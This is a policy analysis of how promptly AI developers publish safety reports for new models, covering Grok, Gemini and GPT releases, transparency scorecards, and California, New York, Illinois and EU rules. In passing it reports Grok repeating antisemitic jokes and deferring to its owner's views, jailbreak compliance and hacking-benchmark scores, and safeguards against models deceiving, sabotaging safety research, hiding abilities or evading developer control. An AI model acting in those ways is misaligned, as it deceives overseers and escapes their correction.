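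Earlier in the week of the launch, a previous version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. Users soon found that the new model sometimes searched for the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier episode and repeated them. xAI said that it had investigated at once, changed the model's instructions and published the changes. At the time, outsiders had no safety report to check their findings against.

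Researchers at rival companies criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results would have called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, also wrote on X that xAI had handled safety irresponsibly. Both work for competitors that had faced criticism over transparency themselves, but their complaint was easy to verify. Willison, an independent software developer, had also noted the missing report on the day of the release.

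xAI itself said nothing. It didn't answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would appear. The nearest thing to a reply came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and advises xAI. He denied that the company had done no safety testing and wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model. He gave no results.

His statement is some evidence that xAI ran tests of some kind, since he was well placed to know and would have risked his reputation by inventing it. But he did not disclose which dangers the tests covered, what the results were or which version of the model xAI used.

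xAI published a model card for Grok 4 dated 20 August 2025. If that was the first version, it came 42 days after the model's release. On 17 July, Nolan had written that xAI appeared to have skipped the report entirely, where other companies had only been late. That was a fair reading at the time, as xAI said nothing in July to indicate that a report was coming.

### What the explanations leave open

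Developers gave three kinds of reasons for missing or late reports: the release wasn't final, the model wasn't at the frontier, or the company had done the testing but hadn't written the report.

OpenAI justified the delay for deep research, and Google for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the grounds that the early release was a preview or limited in access. This argument has some merit, since a company may still be changing a preview, so a report could go out of date quickly, and a small release exposes fewer people to any faults. But neither company explained why early users needed less information than later ones. Users of an unfinished product would seem to need more warning about its faults. The developer also decides when a product counts as finished, so it controls its own deadline. OpenAI at least tied its system card to a definite event, the opening of deep research to Plus users, and published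 it then.

The argument that a model isn't at the frontier works better for some risks than for others. If OpenAI had already examined a stronger model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker one is unlikely to bring a new catastrophic risk, and a full report might be a poor use of staff time. This assumes that the weaker model is weaker at everything that matters, but GPT-4.1 was ahead of the older reasoning models at coding. It also assumes safeguards of the same quality, which the StrongReject score gives some reason to doubt. Test results would show whether both assumptions hold, but a company withholds those results when it decides that the model doesn't need a report. OpenAI could have published a page or two explaining why earlier evaluations covered GPT-4.1, which would have taken little work and let others judge the claim.

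Google on 2 April, OpenAI on 3 February and Hendrycks in a post about Grok 4 all said that the tests were complete and only publication was outstanding. If that was true, the companies knew what they were releasing, which matters most. Outsiders still had to take it on trust, to varying degrees. OpenAI gave a risk rating and said what would trigger publication. Google only promised to publish something later. Hendrycks, who was not speaking officially for xAI, made no such promise.

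None of the three explained why a company with finished results couldn't publish a short summary at launch. A table of risk ratings, with a note on which tests were still under way, would have addressed most of the criticism in these cases.

In the table below, the report dates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4 are the least certain, because the dates on their model cards may be from a later revision.

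| Model | Public release | First safety report | Disclosure lag | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Opened to Plus users on the day of the report |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | December 2024 | Between 3 and 15 April 2025 | Between 3 and 4½ months | General availability on 5 February, 57 to 69 days before the report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | General availability on 17 June; longer report in late June |
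| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | None to measure | Some safety scores online in mid-May |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | Adviser's statement that testing had taken place, by 17 July |

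## How punctual have developers been since?

Since August 2025, the biggest American developers have mostly published their safety reports on release day. The table below has both dates for four flagship releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all four reports came out on release day. The clearest exception is Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose report came out six days after the model. "Not found" in the table means that a date is missing; the developer may still have published a report.

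| Model | Public release | First safety report | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 0 days |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | Not found | 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | Not found | Unknown |
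| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | 12 August 2026 | By 13 August 2026 | 0 or 1 day |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2026 | Not found | Unknown |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced 30 September 2026, with restricted access | Not found | Unknown |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Not found | Not found | Unknown |
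| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | Not found | Not found | Unknown |

Only six of the twelve releases have a calculable lag, and those six come from four companies. The table doesn't show whether Meta, DeepSeek or Mistral is punctual. Claude Opus 5.5 probably came with a system card, since Anthropic says it publishes one alongside each model, but that doesn't establish when the card was published. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a date, but it can't be called early or late without the model's release date.

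Staged launches still make some starting dates debatable. OpenAI first gave Astra to selected customers, so if we count from wider access, the card came slightly before the release. For Argon, the lag may have already started if the first customers are using the model in their own work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which isn't in the table, reached the public on 9 July 2026 after a preview for "trusted partners", according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. The US government had asked for the restriction so that it could assess the model's capabilities. If any partners used GPT-5.6 for their own business during the preview, the lag should be counted from the day they got it.

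A table of flagship models also leaves out most of what developers release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two major launches in early 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and GPT-5.4 on 5 March, along with smaller models and regular updates, such as a change to GPT-5.5 Instant's response style in May. The notes don't give dates for system cards. Whether an update needs its own report depends on how much it changes the model, and the developer usually decides. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 card on the grounds that both used the same underlying model. That is sensible if the two really are alike, but it also lets a company avoid a lag by classing a new product as a variant of an old one.

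### The launch of Grok 4.5

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Musk later folded it into the parent company as SpaceXAI. Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's first model since SpaceX went public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the company sold it mainly as a tool for coding and office work. CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that developers got immediate access on 8 July through SpaceXAI's API, its coding agent Grok Build and the code editor Cursor. SpaceXAI held the model back from its consumer apps, but anyone with a Cursor account could use it on any plan, so this was a public release by any ordinary standard.

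The claim that Grok 4.5 had no model card comes from the trade press. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, wrote that SpaceXAI had released the model with no model card, no system card and "no safety benchmarks of any kind", and contrasted this with the detailed card OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6. The article needs checking, because its byline describes the writer as a "Forkast mind", which suggests an automated author, and it dates the public launch to 9 July, a day later than CNA does. However, Handy AI's *Model Drop*, a newsletter review of the model, also found no card at launch, and noted that xAI had published cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.

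SpaceXAI later published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, six days after the model's release, or five by Park's dating. It covers cyber attacks, biology and chemistry, jailbreaks, refusals and mental health, so Park's description was out of date within a week. However, SpaceXAI writes in the introduction that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail what the model can do and where it is most useful. The card presents coding and office benchmarks first.

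The introduction doesn't mention the delay. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), last updated on launch day, suggests a possible reason. It gives 14 July, the date of the model card, as the date Grok 4.5 would go on the EU market. SpaceXAI may have been working to the European date and launched in America before the card was ready, or the matching dates may be a coincidence. If they were linked, European customers got the model and the card together, while customers elsewhere had the model for six days without the card.

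For the first six days, customers had no model card showing Grok 4.5's risk-relevant results. On CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, it scored 80.4% without its usual safeguards, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 65.5% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. SpaceXAI judged the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry "solid but sub-threshold", meaning below the level that would have called for stronger measures. The company also reported that, when attacked with jailbreaks, the model complied with 0.73% of the requests it should have refused.

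SpaceXAI states that, unless it specifies otherwise, the results come from the final version it deployed. It could still have run some of the tests between 8 and 14 July, so outsiders can't tell whether only the publication was late or some of the testing was too.

#### How finished was the card?

SpaceXAI revised the card on 20 July, twelve days after the launch, and some of the changes matter for judging the risk. The first version listed a CyberGym score of 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 because the model had refused the task. The revised version gives 78.1%, Anthropic's figure for the model without safeguards, and adds two stronger models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. Grok 4.5, which had looked like the most capable hacking tool of three models, ranked third of six after the revision.

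The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. In the first version, Grok 4.5 scored 85.3% on DeepSearchQA, a test of answering questions through web research. In the second, Grok 4.5 scored 38.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 40.7%. Both versions give the same two scores for these models on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases, so somebody probably pasted them into the wrong place. The disclosure lag doesn't measure how carefully the first version was prepared, so a short lag is weaker evidence of good reporting than it looks.

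### Do the scorecards count lateness?

Several groups grade developers on transparency or safety, but their published scores mostly reflect what a company has disclosed by the time someone checks, rather than whether it published on time.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition came out in December 2025. The index scores developers on many separate questions about transparency. The first item in CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, for example, covers how the company acquired its training data, and xAI scored zero because it had disclosed nothing about this. Items like this don't measure lateness, so a company that disclosed the information a week before Stanford's assessors looked would get the same score as one that disclosed it on launch day.

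The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index instead relies on a panel of outside experts, who give each company a letter grade based on evidence the institute collects under a list of indicators. In the July 2026 edition, no developer scored higher than a C+, according to the Center for AI Safety. The grade covers a company's safety practices as a whole, so even if a reviewer marked a company down for a late report, the grade wouldn't show how late it was. The institute's indicator on dangerous-capability tests was about content rather than timing.

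The AI Transparency Atlas, by Mamirov and colleagues, is the most automated of the three. Software searches the web for a model's documentation, three language models separately label each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. The weights favour safety, with 25% of the score for safety evaluations and 20% for critical risks such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. The only item about timing is worth 0.5%, and a developer earns it by stating the model's release date. No item covers the date of the documentation, so a report published six months late can score full marks.

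The scorecards can also rate the same company differently. Mamirov and colleagues place xAI among the frontier developers that reach about 80% on their scale, ahead of most others tested. But on Stanford's first question, xAI had disclosed nothing about model data, which makes up 15% of the Mamirov scale. Ranking well on one of these scorecards therefore isn't a sign of general openness, let alone punctuality.

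The Atlas could be adapted to measure lateness cheaply, since assessing all 50 models cost less than $3. Someone could run the same search every day from a model's launch and record the first day it finds a safety report, which would give the disclosure lag. Mamirov and colleagues already want developers to publish their documentation in a machine-readable format. If that format included the time of first publication, nobody would have to work out lags from title-page dates, which may belong to a revision.

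### What changed the companies' behaviour?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026) and requires a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Lags in the table are slightly longer after that date, so they don't show that the law made developers more punctual. The three releases from 2025 with known lags all had a report on the same day. The three from 2026 had lags of six days, at most one day and zero, an average of about two days.

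It would be wrong to conclude that the law made things worse. The whole increase comes from SpaceXAI, which has no release in the 2025 group, because Grok 4 came out in July of that year. A fairer comparison follows each company over time:

| Developer | Before August 2025 | August to December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 days for deep research; no report for GPT-4.1 | 0 days for GPT-5 | 0 days for GPT-6 Astra |
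| Google | 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 days for Gemini 3 Pro | Unknown |
| xAI, later SpaceXAI | 42 days for Grok 4 | Unknown | 6 days for Grok 4.5; 0 or 1 for Grok 4.6 |

OpenAI and Google improved before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the law didn't yet require them to. Google may have been preparing for it, and had good reason to, since California's governor signed the bill at the end of September 2025, about seven weeks before Gemini 3 Pro was released. GPT-5 came out before the signing, so OpenAI's improvement needs another explanation, and there are several possible explanations. Critics had spent the spring attacking the company over missing reports, and in April it had promised to publish findings with each frontier release. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models had also started to apply five days before the GPT-5 launch. OpenAI might also have written a card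 for GPT-5 without any of this pressure, because it was a much bigger launch than GPT-4.1.

The comparison is uninformative for Anthropic because the company published its card for Opus 4.5 on the day of release, and a law can't shorten a lag that is already zero. At most, SB 53 could keep such a company from starting to publish late, which would appear only as no change in the lag.

SpaceXAI's lag between releasing a model and publishing its card fell while the law stayed the same. xAI had been late to start publishing model cards. According to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it released its first one in August 2025, together with its risk management framework. Eleven months later, with SB 53 in force, the company launched Grok 4.5 without a card. SpaceXAI put Grok 4.6 on the EU market on 12 August 2026, and its model card was online by the next day.

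In the five weeks between the two launches, the company faced public criticism, including an argument from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that it may have broken California law. Public pressure is therefore a plausible cause, but its effect can't be separated from the law's because some of the criticism was about the law. Another possible explanation is that the second card was easier to write, since Grok 4.6 is a further-trained version of Grok 4.5 and SpaceXAI reused some of the earlier card's wording almost unchanged.

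With only six releases, even a much clearer pattern would be weak evidence. Suppose all three 2025 reports had been late and all three 2026 reports on time. There are 20 ways to distribute three late reports among six releases, and one of them puts all three before the law, so chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. This assumes the releases are independent, which they aren't, because two of the 2026 releases come from the same company.

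A better test would compare developers that SB 53 covers with similar ones that it doesn't, over the same months. If only the covered developers became more punctual, public criticism and habit would be less convincing explanations. DeepSeek, based in China, and Mistral, based in France, might be useful for this comparison if the law doesn't cover them, but theirs are the only two rows in the table without dates.

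## What do American state laws require, and have they been enforced?

California's SB 53 sets a deadline for publishing safety reports, which developers' voluntary promises did not. A developer must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model, so a report published the day after release is late. New York and Illinois have enacted laws with the same deadline. By late November 2026, no company was known to have paid a penalty under the California law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had twice accused OpenAI of violating it, but the accusations concerned missing safeguards and assessments rather than late reports.

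### What a developer must publish by release day

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires companies to produce a transparency report, and it places more requirements on large companies than on small ones (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

Every frontier developer must "clearly and conspicuously" publish seven basic facts on its website, none of them about danger: the website's address, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

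A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its safety framework.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Most of a long system card, such as ordinary capability tests, falls outside this narrow definition, so a large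 developer could probably comply with a few pages.

A system card or model card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

Companies may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Redactions can be permanent, but lack of time isn't a permitted reason for them. A company therefore can't postpone a required summary because its staff are still writing it.

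A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a new violation. If it isn't, the maximum fine for a single late report is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing breaks the law without risking this fine.

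### When does deployment begin?

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

The definition contains nothing about general availability, price or the number of users, so a public preview appears to trigger the reporting requirement. Heron, the invented model from the opening section, would need its report by 24 March, when the preview opened, not 5 May. If the twenty invited companies had used Heron for their own business, the report would have been due on 16 March, because the law refers to "a third party" and sets no minimum number. In February 2025, OpenAI published only when a product reached its cheaper subscription plan. That would be hard to defend under this wording, because subscribers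 who pay $200 a month are also third parties.

A developer could claim the exception by arguing that a preview exists mainly to collect feedback. The law is unclear about whether the developer's purpose or the user's counts. But the exception covers evaluating the model, and most people who use a preview want help with their own work. The argument is even weaker if the developer charges for access or tells customers they can build the preview into live products, as Google does in its Gemini guide.

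Under California's SB 53, using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment, however long it lasts. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but the summaries are confidential. So the public can learn nothing from SB 53's reports about a model that a company has used internally for six months but not yet released.

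### Which models need a report?

The deadline applies only to a *frontier model*, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a company that has trained one model above it can still release another below it without a report.

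Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above the threshold, because a transparency report doesn't have to state how much computing was used to train it. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the law covers any model yet. Some models probably met the threshold by January 2026, although Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) claimed that month that none did. The research group Epoch AI estimates that some of xAI's Grok models are above it. OpenAI also wrote a framework to meet SB 53 and, when accused of breaking the law, replied that it had complied, which suggests that it thinks the law covers at least one of its models.

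A modified model needs a new report only if the developer has "substantially" modified it. The law doesn't define the word, but a large developer must write its own test for when a change is big enough, publish it in its safety framework, and follow it. This is an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI could decide on release day that o3-pro didn't need its own system card. Smaller developers don't have to publish a framework, so for them the word has no agreed meaning.

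### Did the legislature relax the deadline?

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written for senators before their final vote, describes a stricter rule than the one in force. The analysis states that a developer must publish its report "before deploying" a model, and omits the law's option of publishing on the same day.

I think the analysts shortened the phrase, and that lawmakers did not soften the deadline at the last moment. The analysts were describing the version of 5 September 2025. The Assembly voted a week later, and the Senate then had only to accept the Assembly's amendments, which left little room for another change. Law firms shorten the phrase in the same way. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* uses "before deploying", although the Illinois act allows same-day publication.

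The Senate analysis isn't a reliable guide to the law's exact wording. It quotes supporters who believed the Attorney General could redefine which developers the law covers, but the enacted text only lets the state's Department of Technology recommend changes.

The evidence that the required contents changed is stronger. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the amendments that made SB 53 a transparency bill. A later California State Assembly committee analysis describes further amendments that would require developers to include their capability thresholds in the transparency report and disclose when a model exceeded them. The enacted law puts the thresholds in the safety framework and requires only summaries of assessments and results in the report, so a reader may need both documents to understand how worrying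 a result is.

A year earlier, Wiener had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training began and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 lets a company release a model with alarming test results if it publishes the results on time and follows its own framework.

### Three launches from 2025 under the California rule

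SB 53 wasn't in force during the disputes of 2025, but applying it to three of those launches shows which words decide the outcome.

For **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, Google's best defence would have been that the experimental release was mainly for evaluation. I doubt this would have worked, because Google advertised the model to the public as its best. Without that defence, the report would have been due at the launch on 25 March, 22 days before Google published one.

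Google's April model card might not have ended the breach, because it left out the dangerous-capability results that SB 53 requires large developers to summarise by release day. Google might not have complied until it published its longer report in late June. This assumes that Google used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, since SB 53's reporting requirements don't apply to models trained with fewer.

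OpenAI said it did not write a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That reason would have been irrelevant under SB 53, which sets its threshold in computing operations, regardless of how a model ranks. A model can score below the same developer's other models on most tests and still be above the threshold.

If GPT-4.1 was above the threshold, OpenAI owed a report on release day, 14 April, and never published one. The refusal and jailbreak scores it posted in May wouldn't have met the requirement, since they don't cover catastrophic risks. OpenAI might have argued that it had only modified an existing model, and not substantially. But it had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o "across the board", which would have weakened that argument.

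It is harder to tell whether SB 53 covers the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1. Developers often make a small model by training it on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the larger model's computing counts towards the smaller model's total. If it doesn't, a developer could distil a very capable model that stays below the law's computing threshold.

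Grok 4 is the clearest case on timing. xAI didn't call the launch a trial, and it published the model card 42 days later. Epoch AI estimates that the model was above the threshold. xAI's adviser said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but that statement wouldn't have met the requirement, because a developer must publish the report on its own website.

It is less clear what the law would have required of xAI. If its revenue was below $500 million, it needed to publish only the seven basic facts and couldn't have been fined. But the law adds together the revenue of businesses under common control, so xAI's obligations would have depended on Elon Musk's other companies.

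| Model | Report due | First report | Delay | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days, or about three months if the first card was incomplete | Whether training exceeded 10^26 operations; whether an "experimental" launch counts as evaluation |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report | Whether training exceeded 10^26 operations; the meaning of "substantially" if OpenAI built it from an older model |
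| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | The combined revenue of xAI and its affiliates, which determines the contents and any fine |

In July 2026, when SB 53 was in force, the same company published Grok 4.5's card six days after releasing the model. If the model is above the law's threshold, the delay looks like a clear breach.

### New York and Illinois

New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, and rewrote it before it took effect. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one. Under the amended law, a transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence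 Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

A developer that meets California's deadline should therefore meet New York's. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's cap stays the same for repeat violations, so a company that is repeatedly late would risk larger fines in New York.

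Illinois set the same deadline in its law, SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act uses the words "before, or concurrently with", and The Paypers reports that the act takes effect at the start of 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as posted on the legislature's website, is an earlier version than the one signed. It exempts access for "researching" a model as well as for developing or evaluating it. This bears on timing because companies sometimes label early releases "research previews", and one of them might claim the exemption. The claim would be weak, because the exemption covers research into the model, and customers of a research preview mostly use the model for other purposes.

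The Illinois requirements also have a timing gap. Large developers would not need a safety framework until 1 January 2028, yet their transparency reports must summarise assessments carried out under that framework. A company could therefore argue that, for 2027, Illinois required it to publish a report on time but not to include much in it. The gap is less important because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

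### No federal deadline

Congress hasn't set its own deadline. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview that PYMNTS summarised in late November 2026, covers several bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. None of the proposals had become law.

This also means that no new act of Congress had displaced the state deadlines. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a future act could remove California's rule without naming it. A developer can already ask to follow a designated federal standard instead of California's, but only for reporting safety incidents, not for the transparency report.

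The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or disclose who took part. Federal officials may therefore examine a model well before any state's deadline without the public learning anything from the tests.

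In September the president and executives from six companies also signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal requirement, penalty or supervising agency.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. Within days of the release, the Midas Project made its first accusation against OpenAI under SB 53, arguing that the company had released the model without those safeguards.

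SB 53 makes this a legal question because a large developer must comply with its own framework. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the document, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Fortune quotes the company as saying that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in testing.

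OpenAI published the report with the model, so the report wasn't late. That timing let critics compare the risk rating with the framework in the first week.

OpenAI's answer is plausible, but a rule has limited force if the company that wrote it can explain what it means when it first matters. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only a court could settle whether OpenAI had modified its rule or only explained it, which depends on how ambiguous the original was.

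### The complaint about GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the evidence, which concerns the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May.

OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier came with required protections. But OpenAI gave no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but then requires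 them to follow those rules.

The list includes a preview that only trusted partners could use. OpenAI wrote a system card for it, which suggests that the company doesn't wait for a full public launch before reporting.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements. OpenAI had introduced the framework in similar terms.

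This defence is stronger for cyber risk than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber risk at the highest level of the Preparedness Framework, so the missing cyber tier may be little more than a missing label. The Midas Project says that the framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, no equivalent result exists under another name. The category also has a basis in the law, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user.

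Harmful manipulation isn't in that definition, so its omission matters mainly because OpenAI promised to assess it. OpenAI's table of contents gives each of the four categories its own heading under "Risk tiers", which also counts against the idea that the tiers were only explanatory.

### Is a missing part a late part?

OpenAI published the Astra card on release day, 3 September, so its disclosure lag is zero. But under SB 53, a large developer must also "include in the transparency report" each of the required summaries by the time of deployment. If OpenAI owed a summary on loss of control, it missed that deadline. When Fortune reported the complaint on 14 September, the summary would have been 11 days late for Astra and 67 days late for GPT-5.6, counting from that model's public release on 9 July.

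The law requires summaries of assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, but outsiders don't know which assessments OpenAI conducted. If its staff assessed the risk of losing control of Astra before the launch but left the results out of the card, then that part of the report was published late. If they made the assessment only after the launch, the testing was late as well.

If the assessment was never made, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to summarise and that the card was complete. That would give it a better defence under the reporting clause than a company that made the assessment but didn't disclose it. OpenAI would still be liable for breaking its own framework, and publishing something later wouldn't change that.

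I would therefore treat a missing part of a report as late when the law requires it and the developer has the results. If the developer never ran the test, the fault is failing to test, and calling it lateness understates it. I can't tell from OpenAI's reply whether an assessment exists.

Measuring the lag between a model's release and its first safety report misses the problem, so a regulator would do better to record when each required summary appeared.

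### Who checks?

As of late November 2026, neither complaint is known to have led to a lawsuit or fine, although the Attorney General could be investigating without announcing it. The Midas Project can't bring a case itself, because SB 53 lets only the Attorney General do so.

SB 53 was never likely to be enforced quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the Attorney General to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and his own suspicions. The state's Department of Justice also said it couldn't carry out the law without new funding, according to the California Senate Rules Committee, and expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff positions.

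A late report should be the easiest breach to catch, since anyone can compare its publication date with the model's release date. Proving the breach is harder, because the Attorney General must also show that the model is above the computing threshold, and the developer holds the records of how much computing was used. The Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

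Illinois will go further. Under the bill text, an independent auditor will check each large developer's compliance every year from 2028, with access to unredacted documents. The reporting deadline is in the same section as the audit requirement, so the auditor would have to check whether reports were on time.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, have followed the California law from the start. When it passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. Carnegie's longer report of November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is about putting such laws into practice. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives incident reports. The report's summary gives three examples of early choices that will shape the system: which companies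 to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents. These examples don't include the date of the transparency report. The summary comes closest to publication timing when it predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, but that prediction is about when companies test rather than when they publish.

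California may soon require AI companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom released recommendations for this on 18 November, which would also have the state set baseline standards, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). He had recently signed two bills on outside verifiers and auditors of AI systems. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, a company could no longer decide alone which assessments its release-day report has to summarise.

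## What must the EU's regulator receive by release day?

In the European Union, the fullest safety report on a new model goes to a regulator, and the public may get only a summary. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice give a confidential Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of general-purpose AI models. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, although the AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days later. But the Code is voluntary, and the law it supports, the AI Act, sets no deadline for such a report.

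### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the main documentation duty. Providers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must write technical documentation covering each model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office "upon request". They can therefore keep the documents in their own files until the Commission asks for them. Each request under the European Commission's *Article 91* has its own deadline.

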